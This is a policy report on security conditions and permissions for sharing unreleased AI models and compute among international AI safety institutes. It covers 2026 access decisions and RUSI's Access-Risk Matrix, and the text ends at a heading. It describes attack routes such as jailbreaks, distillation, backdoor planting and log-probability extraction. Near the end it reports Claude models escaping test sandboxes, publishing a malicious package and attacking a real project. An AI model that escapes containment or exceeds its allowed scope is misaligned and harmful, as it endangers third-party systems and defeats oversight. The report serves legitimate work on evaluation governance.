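# Security conditions for access to shared compute and models in international AI safety collaborations

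## What AI safety institutes share, and why access carries security conditions

An AI safety institute, or AI security institute as some governments now call it, is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and advises government, developers and the public about their risks. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, for example, funds outside researchers, runs government-commissioned projects, publishes guidance and takes part in joint tests with foreign counterparts. The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers.

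An AI safety institute in one country may want to test an unreleased model from a company in another, or run experiments on another government's computers. Someone then has to decide how well the institute must protect what it receives. That decision depends first on what institutes currently share, which is less than the word "network" might suggest.

### The Network and its members

The Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science came out at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network"). The United States was the Network's first chair, according to NIST's launch fact sheet, *U.S.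 Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024). The American institute is part of NIST, the US standards agency.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised each other fairly little. Their *Mission statement* (2024) describes a forum for technical expertise and sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It qualifies every mention of sharing. Members would share research results and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", and information and technical tools "where appropriate". It does not list unreleased models or computing time among the things to be shared.

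At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), listed them after a further meeting in Seoul. Germany has no seat of its own, and its government decided to found an institute only on 8 June 2026 (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*).

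The members do not all want the same thing from the Network. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute says its aim is technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A measurement science forum whose members have different national aims is not an obvious place to set up a common security regime, and the Network has not set one up so far.

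### What members share, and what they arrange elsewhere

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes share methods, test software, joint exercises and results. In the first joint exercise, led by American, British and Singaporean experts in 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements about material that the tester has supplied. They ran the model on two software platforms, Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from the United Kingdom, and recorded their settings so that they could compare approaches. They learned that small differences in method can affect the results. Nobody had to reveal a secret for this exercise, because Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1, the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run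 the model without the developer.

Two more exercises followed. In February 2025 members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). In July 2025 they tested AI agents, systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The AI Office, the European Union's member, was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant, nine of the ten.

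The Network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), followed in July 2026. It is a manual for outside evaluators on how to choose a test, set it up, keep logs and find errors. On security, it advises evaluators to disable internet access where a test does not need it, isolate the test environment (the machines, tools and network connections in which the model runs), and record whether the model's safeguards were on or off. The isolation is mainly meant to stop a model from cheating on the test or damaging the system around it, rather than to prevent theft by outsiders. The guidance does not cover who may handle a sensitive model or where the machines should be located.

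There is also no security requirement for members in the mission statement or in the consensus areas that the Network published in February 2026. As far as the public documents show, a member can keep its seat without holding a certificate, clearing its staff or accepting an inspection. Governments may have settled some of this in private, but on the public record the members have not even agreed what to share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the British account of that consensus, lists this among the open questions.

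Individual authors and members have gone somewhat further. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, argued that the two institutes should share some categories of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. She starts from the fact that both institutes, unlike most members, are in countries with frontier AI companies. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from July 2026, comes closest to setting a security condition of any post in the Network's own series. It would let evaluators give sensitive findings to governments and designated evaluation networks "under appropriate controls", and would release datasets about weapons or cyberattacks only after careful vetting, to recipients with a need to know. It specifies neither the controls nor the vetting, so an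 official could not approve a transfer from the text alone.

Institutes share compute and unreleased models through other arrangements. In the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, which predates the Canadian institute, the two governments committed to sharing their computational resources. The British institute would also share its priority time on the UK AI Research Resource, a national computing facility, for joint research with the Canadians. This bilateral promise is the clearest public example of compute sharing between two institutes, but it specifies neither an amount nor a security condition.

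Access to models usually depends on the company that develops them. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, eight developers agreed to let the British institute check their models before launch, but the institute then had trouble getting access, as The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported. The American institute reached an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Canada's has a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Institutes outside the Network can make such deals too. In October 2026, OpenAI agreed to work with NASK, a Polish national research institute, on ways to evaluate its increasingly capable systems, as reported in The Standard's *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research*. Belonging to the Network does not guarantee access, since in 2026 the US government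 asked American developers to keep unreleased models from the British institute and then reversed course, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

There is no sign that members have a common pool of models or compute. A member that wants access to either must ask the company or government that owns or controls it, and that provider will want to know what happens to it afterwards.

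### What a request for access consists of

The most limited form of access is querying, in which a tester sends the model a question or task and reads the answer, much as a customer does. The model stays on the provider's machines. In many test programs, software automatically sends thousands of queries and scores the answers.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples that the tester selects, which changes the weights and in effect produces a new version of the model. Testers want it because a short period of training can bring out an ability that the model does not show in response to ordinary queries. A provider can run the training on its own machines at the tester's instruction, so the tester can change the weights without holding a copy of them.

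A reduced-safeguard model is a version from which the developer has removed some refusals or filters. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers. These safeguards protect the public but hinder testing, because testers need to know whether the model could explain how to make a pathogen, and a refusal doesn't show that.

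Compute is measured in GPU-hours. A GPU is the kind of processor on which most AI models run, and one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. The unit doesn't specify how many processors run at once, so 50,000 GPU-hours could be 100 processors running for about three weeks or 1,000 running for a little over two days.

### Why better tests put more at risk

Testers have good reasons to ask for more than queries to a model's public version. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability, as the main concern. A model may score low because it refuses a task, or because the tester has only a few days to find the right way to pose it. The developer may then read the low score as a sign of safety and release the model. Access to a version without refusals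 removes one source of this error, fine-tuning and a view of the model's internal workings reduce others, and more time helps with all of them. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access also makes testers less likely to overstate a danger, because they can repeat and adjust their tests.

The same access is about as useful to a thief as to a tester. Charnock and colleagues give the example of interfaces that return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next piece of text. Testers use them to get steadier measurements, but an attacker can use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture that the developer keeps secret. A tester who is allowed to fine-tune a model and examine its filters will also learn how to get past those filters, and the tester's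 notes would help anyone trying to do the same to the public version. If weights leave the provider's machines, the whole model could be stolen.

All of this can happen even if the institute is honest. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk in outside testing, including model theft and deliberate manipulation, but also accidental exposure, stolen passwords, and access that stays open after the test is over. A well-meaning institute with poor account management is exposed to the last three.

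A request for shallow access to a model can be dangerous even if it leaves the weights secure. Charnock and colleagues class queries to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests as black-box access, the shallowest of their three levels, because the tester sees only outputs. But they also point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack.

How far security measures can resolve the conflict is currently a matter of judgement. Charnock and colleagues think the risks can likely be mitigated, and point to practices in other industries such as temporary accounts, permissions limited to the task, reading rooms on the provider's premises and screened personnel. The analogy is fairly good for private testing firms, which a provider can bind by contract. It is weaker for a foreign government's institute, because contracts are hard to enforce against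 a state and the institute may have colleagues elsewhere in its government who want the material for their own purposes. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, limited their work to private evaluators and independent researchers, excluding government regulators. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from a meeting in May 2026, records that there is still no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards.

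### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a Network member's institute has 20 staff, none of whom has a security clearance. The institute holds a certificate for a common office security standard. It asks for query access to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, permission to fine-tune that model, and 50,000 GPU-hours on another member's cluster.

The three requests carry different risks. The queries could produce dangerous answers. Fine-tuning could remove the model's remaining safeguards and would teach the staff how to do it. The GPU-hours put the cluster and its other users at risk, and possibly the model too if the institute plans to run it there. The model probably belongs to a company and the cluster to a government. The certificate is evidence that the institute manages its office systems with some care, but it does not show whether the institute could keep out a foreign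 intelligence service.

The official who handles the requests should first establish who has the power to grant them, because a government does not own a company's model. Next, the official sorts the three requests by what each would put at risk and chooses how the institute will reach the model. That choice has to come before any decision about the level of protection, because an institute that sends queries to a machine in the provider's building has far less to guard than one that keeps a copy of the weights. The cluster needs its own conditions. The governments must then agree on the standard in a form both can rely on, and settle how to check that the institute meets it and how to end access if it doesn't. A 20-person institute without cleared staff may fail on the second request and pass on the third, so the official also needs something to offer a member that cannot meet the full standard,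 perhaps through tiers of membership.

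## Find out who can grant or withdraw access

The provider or its government can refuse access even to a member that passes a security check. In 2026 several institutes and agencies lost access to American models or never got it, and the reasons given publicly did not include poor protection of what they had received. An official who starts with the security standard may spend months on a request that had no chance of approval.

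### Four permissions besides the security check

Access depends first on the developer's consent. Even UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to submit a model without explaining why. A developer's ordinary terms of service may also exclude a member. Anthropic, for instance, bars organisations registered or headquartered in a country it does not list as supported, according to the Russian news report *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (72news.ru, 2026).

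The developer's government may also have to approve the transfer. Export controls are national rules requiring permission before technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. The American rules cover intangible technology as well as goods. Lawfare explains that, under their "deemed export" provision, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. It has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security.

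It is unclear whether these rules apply to model queries. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls it an unsettled question whether a provider has "exported" anything when it answers a prompt from abroad. This uncertainty is little help to a foreign institute, because the developer decides whether to comply. A government can also ask a company to withhold a model, which leaves the institute no licence decision to see or contest.

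The owner of shared compute sets the terms of use, but the chips may also be subject to separate conditions. The US export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access. The rule is meant to stop buyers from avoiding chip restrictions by renting the same chips in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

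The new rule is mostly about China. According to another law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. A Network member's institute is not such a company. But suppliers must now find out how data centres check their customers, including who owns or controls them, so an institute that asks for GPU-hours can expect questions about itself. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, a Network member, with an exception for certain US-related parties.

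The same rule removed a January 2025 control on model weights that the government had said it would not enforce. Models can still be subject to export controls. In June, the Commerce Department used other powers to restrict two of them.

The member's own law is the fourth thing to check. A freedom of information act might oblige the institute to release records that the developer wants kept confidential, or a reporting duty might oblige it to tell another agency about a breach. Such duties change: the British government planned in October to tighten the reporting of AI-related breaches by companies that run critical national infrastructure, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). None of the refusals described below is known to have been based on the recipient's own law, but only the member can find out whether its law poses a problem, and it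 should do so before signing anything.

### Mythos and Fable, spring and summer 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Foreign access was uneven from the start. Semafor reported that Anthropic denied EU regulators access in the spring. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would give the EU its latest model. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that diplomacy helped the banks. Semafor gave no reason for Anthropic's refusal, and nothing indicates that anyone had compared the regulators' security with the banks'.

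Australian security agencies received a preview of Mythos around the end of May and lost it about two weeks later. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was the public version with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group.

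According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

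Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that the company had no way to check its users' nationality, so it could not exclude only foreigners. Even checking log-ins might not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig point out that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, which can give a foreign employee access to a model without an account. An institute that connects a model to its own test software could have the same difficulty.

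Mayer Brown (2026), also a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter, the power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the power to tell a company that specific exports need a licence. S&P Global reported that the head of BIS, Mr Kessler, later defended the decision to members of Congress, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he said that another part of the Commerce Department did this work and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American institute. One Network member may therefore have supplied the assessment used to justify an order that cut off all the others.

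The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). About 100 US organisations regained access to the model, according to press reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". He could have meant Anthropic's safeguards or the partners'. If he meant the partners', this is the only decision of the year in which the recipients' own security is likely to have been a factor.

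On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after 18 days. Lutnick said this was because Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". The company had added a filter against the reported technique and promised the government more early access to models that could affect national security. All of these terms bound the developer, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

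Fable returned to the public in early July. Mythos returned only to a set of US organisations, and Australian agencies still had no access, as Information Age reported that month. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners, but nobody gave a reason specific to Australia. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, is one of the Australian agencies that deal with the Americans on these models, and it presumably protects secrets better than most AI safety institutes could. UK AISI, by contrast, was testing Mythos 5 in July, when the model tried to attack a real software project during a test, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

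OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. In late June the administration asked it to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". An executive order earlier that month had promised a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and had ruled out making it a licensing regime. OpenAI executives said the process did not exist yet, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

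By August the government was reportedly approving the lists of organisations that could use the most capable models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeats a CNBC report that cited two unnamed people. The White House called participation voluntary. If the two people are right, the developer's consent had become hard to separate from its government's permission, and a foreign institute needed both.

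### Mythos 5.1, Astra and Argon, autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported the omission. Anthropic gave no reason for it, but the launch announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". In a letter that month, UK AISI wrote that, by Anthropic's account, nobody outside the United States had it. The restriction therefore applied to everyone outside the country and was not a judgement of UK AISI.

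UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its public release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro. So within about a week, the same institute, presumably with the same staff and security, got the most powerful model from one American developer, OpenAI, but not from another, Anthropic. The institute's security could explain the difference only if Anthropic had asked for much more protection than OpenAI, and nobody has suggested that it did.

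A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which summarises the reporting, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The reporting relies on unnamed officials. A senior American official gave Politico the reason, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to models that the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5.

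The American official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is consistent with the British test of Astra if American testers had already seen the model. The statement does not establish why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the story came out, although withholding it would be consistent with that policy.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Representatives of the president and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to Butcher. American officials gave no explanation, and there was no report that UK AISI had changed its security in the meantime.

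The next day, Narayan said publicly that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. The announcement did not name the other models, so it is unclear whether UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The evaluation of Argon is weak evidence of a reversal because the request Politico described went to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google.

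Better evidence came on 1 December, when UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had both completed the institute's hardest simulated cyberattack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute ran them without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Early access to a reduced-safeguard model was working again, at least with OpenAI.

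### Security, policy and commercial grounds

A refusal on security grounds means the provider doubts whether the recipient can protect the model. A refusal on policy grounds comes from a government's aims, such as testing first or keeping a capability at home. A refusal on commercial grounds comes from the developer's interests, such as protecting trade secrets before a launch or saving staff time. The word "security" makes these grounds harder to tell apart. The June order was a security measure, but the worry was the strength of Fable's safeguards and the spread of the model, which no foreign institute could have resolved by improving its own protection.

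| Decision in 2026 | Apparent ground | Was the recipient's own security part of it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulators denied Mythos, spring | Not stated | Not as far as reported | Press report |
| Three Japanese banks given Mythos, spring | Possibly diplomacy | Not as far as reported | Press report, unconfirmed |
| Foreign nationals barred from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | Weakness in the model's safeguards, applied by nationality | No | Anthropic and the head of BIS, on the record |
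| US "trusted partners" given Mythos 5, 26 June | Security and nationality | Possibly | Government letter quoted in the press |
| Controls lifted, 30 June | The developer's promises | No | Government letter quoted in the press |
| Australian agencies still without Mythos, July | Not stated | Not as far as reported | Press report |
| UK AISI not given Mythos 5.1, September | Not stated; US organisations only | Not as far as reported | Anthropic's announcement and UK AISI's letter |
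| US testers to go first, September | Policy | No | Unnamed American and British officials |
| Request reversed, October | Policy | Not as far as reported | Telegraph report; the minister confirmed access only |

None of the refusals was openly commercial, but a developer can easily give a security reason for a business decision, and the official will often not learn the real reason. The official can ask the provider what would change the answer. If the provider names a control that the institute lacks, the institute can install it. If the provider names a date or another government's approval, better locks and more clearances will not help, and the institute should wait or refer the matter to diplomats.

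### Testing first, and the fear of dependence

The American case for going first is that a model that finds software flaws could be used to attack American networks. The official who spoke to Politico said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. The government is also able to test early, since in May it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The British results from December make the worry about attacks more credible, because GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours for a test that had taken five months to design, build and secure.

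This argument supports a delay of some weeks while American defenders fix the flaws the model finds. It is a much weaker reason to keep an allied institute out for longer, because a small team testing under agreed conditions adds little to the risk that the model will spread, and may find dangers the first team missed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said in November that the administration should not have withheld Mythos from partners in Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (HeadTopics, *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*).

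People in Britain and Australia complain more about depending on American technology than about any single refusal. The Financial Times, as relayed by ITPro, reported that British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Even when Narayan announced that access was in place, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University told Information Age that a model could be "restricted one week and cleared for export the next", and argued for building Australian capability. David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors wanted Australia to be first in line for American models but understood why the Americans were careful about who got them.

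Most members cannot afford to build a frontier model at home, so their practical remedy is to make access to foreign models more reliable. A formal agreement between governments could help, although the one announced in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises exchanges of information and does not guarantee either side access to a model.

### The four permissions in the invented case

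Suppose the developer in the invented case is American and the cluster belongs to a third country's government. The 20-person institute then needs answers to several questions about who can grant or withdraw access before anyone looks at its office security certificate.

To run the queries, the institute needs the developer's consent to use a version of the model with reduced safeguards. It should also ask whether the US government has tested the model yet and whether the government has to approve the institute by name. No general rule requires that approval, but if the reports from August and September are accurate, the developer may not act without it.

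Fine-tuning needs the developer's separate approval, because permission to query a model does not include permission to change it. If the institute wants to keep the resulting weights, it should get legal advice on export control, since sending weights abroad looks much more like an export than answering a prompt does.

The 50,000 GPU-hours depend on the cluster's owner, who may have to answer to its chip supplier. To run the American model on that cluster, the institute must also go back to the developer, and possibly to the US government, for permission. Research on a model with published weights avoids most of these approvals. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review that the US government was planning in August would cover only closed models, which developers keep under tight control. This third request could therefore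 go ahead while the other two wait.

The institute's own lawyers, meanwhile, need to check that it can keep the developer's secrets under its national law.

Suppose the institute had done everything a security officer could ask over the winter: it had obtained clearances for all 20 staff, moved into a guarded building and passed an inspection. In early June 2026, the developer gave it access to Mythos 5. The institute would still have lost that access on the evening of 12 June because its staff were foreign nationals, and no certificate would have exempted them. When the controls ended on 30 June, it might still have been waiting for access, as the Australian agencies were.

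The official can limit the damage by asking for the permissions before the institute pays for the security. The developer and its government should each state in writing whether they object in principle, which model and kind of access their answer covers, and when it expires. The institute also needs a list of the nationalities of its staff and contractors, because an order like the one in June applies to people as well as institutions. Its test plan should name a backup model, from another developer and preferably another country, in case the first becomes unavailable. The parties should agree beforehand what happens to unfinished work and stored results if access is suspended.

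## Sort requests by what each would put at risk

Once the developer and the governments involved have confirmed that they do not object in principle, the official needs to know what the institute could do with the access and what could go wrong. "Access to the model" is too vague, because it covers both a tester who can only send questions and one who can retrain the model, and the two pose different risks to the provider.

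### Three levels of access to a model

Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale of three access levels because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't define the "appropriate" access that developers should give outside testers. Hurel and colleagues later adopted the scale.

At AL1, or black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. The tester may also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and may query a version that does not refuse requests or switch off the safety filters. None of this changes the model or shows its inner workings. For example, a tester could ask the model a thousand times to find a flaw in a piece of software and count how often it succeeds.

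At AL2, or grey-box access, the tester can also fine-tune the model on their own examples, adjust how it selects each next piece of text, read log-probabilities, and see how the filters responded to a given prompt. A tester who suspects that a model is better at chemistry than its test score indicates could train it briefly on solved problems and see whether the score rises sharply.

AL3, or white-box access, lets the tester read and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, and see how a small change to each weight would affect the result. The tester can also fine-tune the model with a custom loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error in training. This access could help show whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside testers had not yet tried white-box methods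 on closed models.

Higher levels also come with more documents. Even at AL1, the developer describes how its filters work and allows at least 20 working days for the tests. At AL3, it would also hand over full reports of its own tests and the thresholds that trigger its filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats source code, training data and internal test results separately, as "outside-the-box" access. The distinction is useful to an official because an institute may need many documents but little power over the model, or the reverse.

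The levels describe how deeply a tester can inspect and change a model. They don't specify where the model is held, since a provider can offer some white-box methods through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. They are also a poor guide to danger, because queries to a model with reduced safeguards count only as AL1.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a more direct guide to danger, the Access–Risk Matrix by Hurel and colleagues. The matrix lists kinds of access in rows and kinds of risk in columns. Its eight rows are queries, reading the model's internals, writing to them, configuration, training data, evaluation data and results, the tools and connections around the model, and compute infrastructure. The paper gives the number of access types as six in one place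 and seven in another.

There are seven risk categories. Model theft means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built the model to build something similar. Model manipulation alters the model, for example by planting a hidden backdoor, while a jailbreak gets around the safety training of an unchanged model. The other three are accidental exposure, credential compromise (stolen passwords or keys) and access persistence (access that stays open after the test). The table also has a column for weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, which can result from any of the seven.

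A "high" rating means that the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps meaningfully but is not the main route, and "low" means that its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings measure how much a kind of access contributes to a risk, not how much damage would follow, so the damage can differ greatly between two "high" ratings.

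Hurel and colleagues developed the matrix in three online workshops between October and December 2025. The first was on defining the risks, the second on matching them to types of access, and the third on reducing them. Thirty-nine experts contributed, including engineers, testers, security specialists and policy people. Some came from frontier AI companies. Participants commented on drafts between workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper in early 2026.

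Four of the eight rows, here turned into columns, matter most for the requests in the invented case:

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals, including weights | Writing to internals, including weights | Compute infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |
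| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High | High |

The main risk of read access is that the model will leak. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent without anyone having to break into Meta.

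Hurel and colleagues consider write access the riskiest, because whoever has it can tamper with the model's behaviour directly. They rate its theft risk as only medium, perhaps because a tester can fine-tune a model without holding a copy of it. With compute infrastructure, the danger comes from logins, which attackers value highly. This kind of access is also the hardest to detect and revoke.

### Why queries alone carry risk

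Queries rank among the least risky kinds of access, but they still have one "high" rating and four "medium" ones. The "high" rating is for jailbreaks, because a tester who sends thousands of prompts learns which ones the model refuses and which get through. One of the "medium" ratings is for theft, because queries can be used to copy a model through distillation. OpenAI alleged in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models this way, using large numbers of automated queries. If so, DeepSeek needed only the interface that OpenAI offered its customers.

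Stolen or badly managed logins can also give unauthorised people access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic began investigating a report that a small group of unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company had found no sign of a breach of its own systems. As far as public reports show, nobody copied the weights, but the group may have been able to use a model that Anthropic had restricted for fear of hackers.

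Test results are also sensitive. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure of evaluation data "high" because test results can reveal a model's known weaknesses. Even an institute with the shallowest possible access will accumulate such results on its own office computers.

The matrix's ratings for queries are probably too low for a reduced-safeguard model. It has a single row for queries and does not distinguish a model that refuses dangerous requests from one that doesn't. It bases its "medium" rating for weaponisation on leaked documents about dangerous capabilities and on jailbreaks that spread. An attacker may not need a jailbreak to misuse a reduced-safeguard model, so an official should treat the weaponisation risk as high.

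### How far the ratings apply to institutes

The ratings are expert judgements, informed by research and public incidents where these exist. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to reclassification, and admit that some of the threats are hypothetical. There is no evidence that Google's support for the project influenced any rating, but Google has an interest in how the risks are rated because outside testers want to examine its models.

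Hurel and colleagues covered only private testers, so applying their matrix to the Network is an inference. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from June 2026, likewise distinguishes between access by governments, by independent evaluators and by companies that defend their own systems. Most of the technical reasoning should still apply, since a stolen password works the same way whoever it belonged to, but the people who would want to steal it may be different. A foreign intelligence service has more reason to target a government institute than a small testing firm, partly because the institute may hold material from several developers. An official could therefore reasonably raise the ratings for theft and credential compromise, although nobody has published a version of the matrix for institutes.

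The matrix also leaves out harm that the model causes by itself, because it covers only risks that people create or make worse. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from supposedly isolated test environments and entered the systems of three organisations. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that one of the models published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded, and that another scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Anthropic had found a fourth case by September, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. This kind of accident can happen without a thief or a careless password, so for cybersecurity tests the official should add a column to the matrix for the model's own behaviour.

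### Thurnherr's two tests

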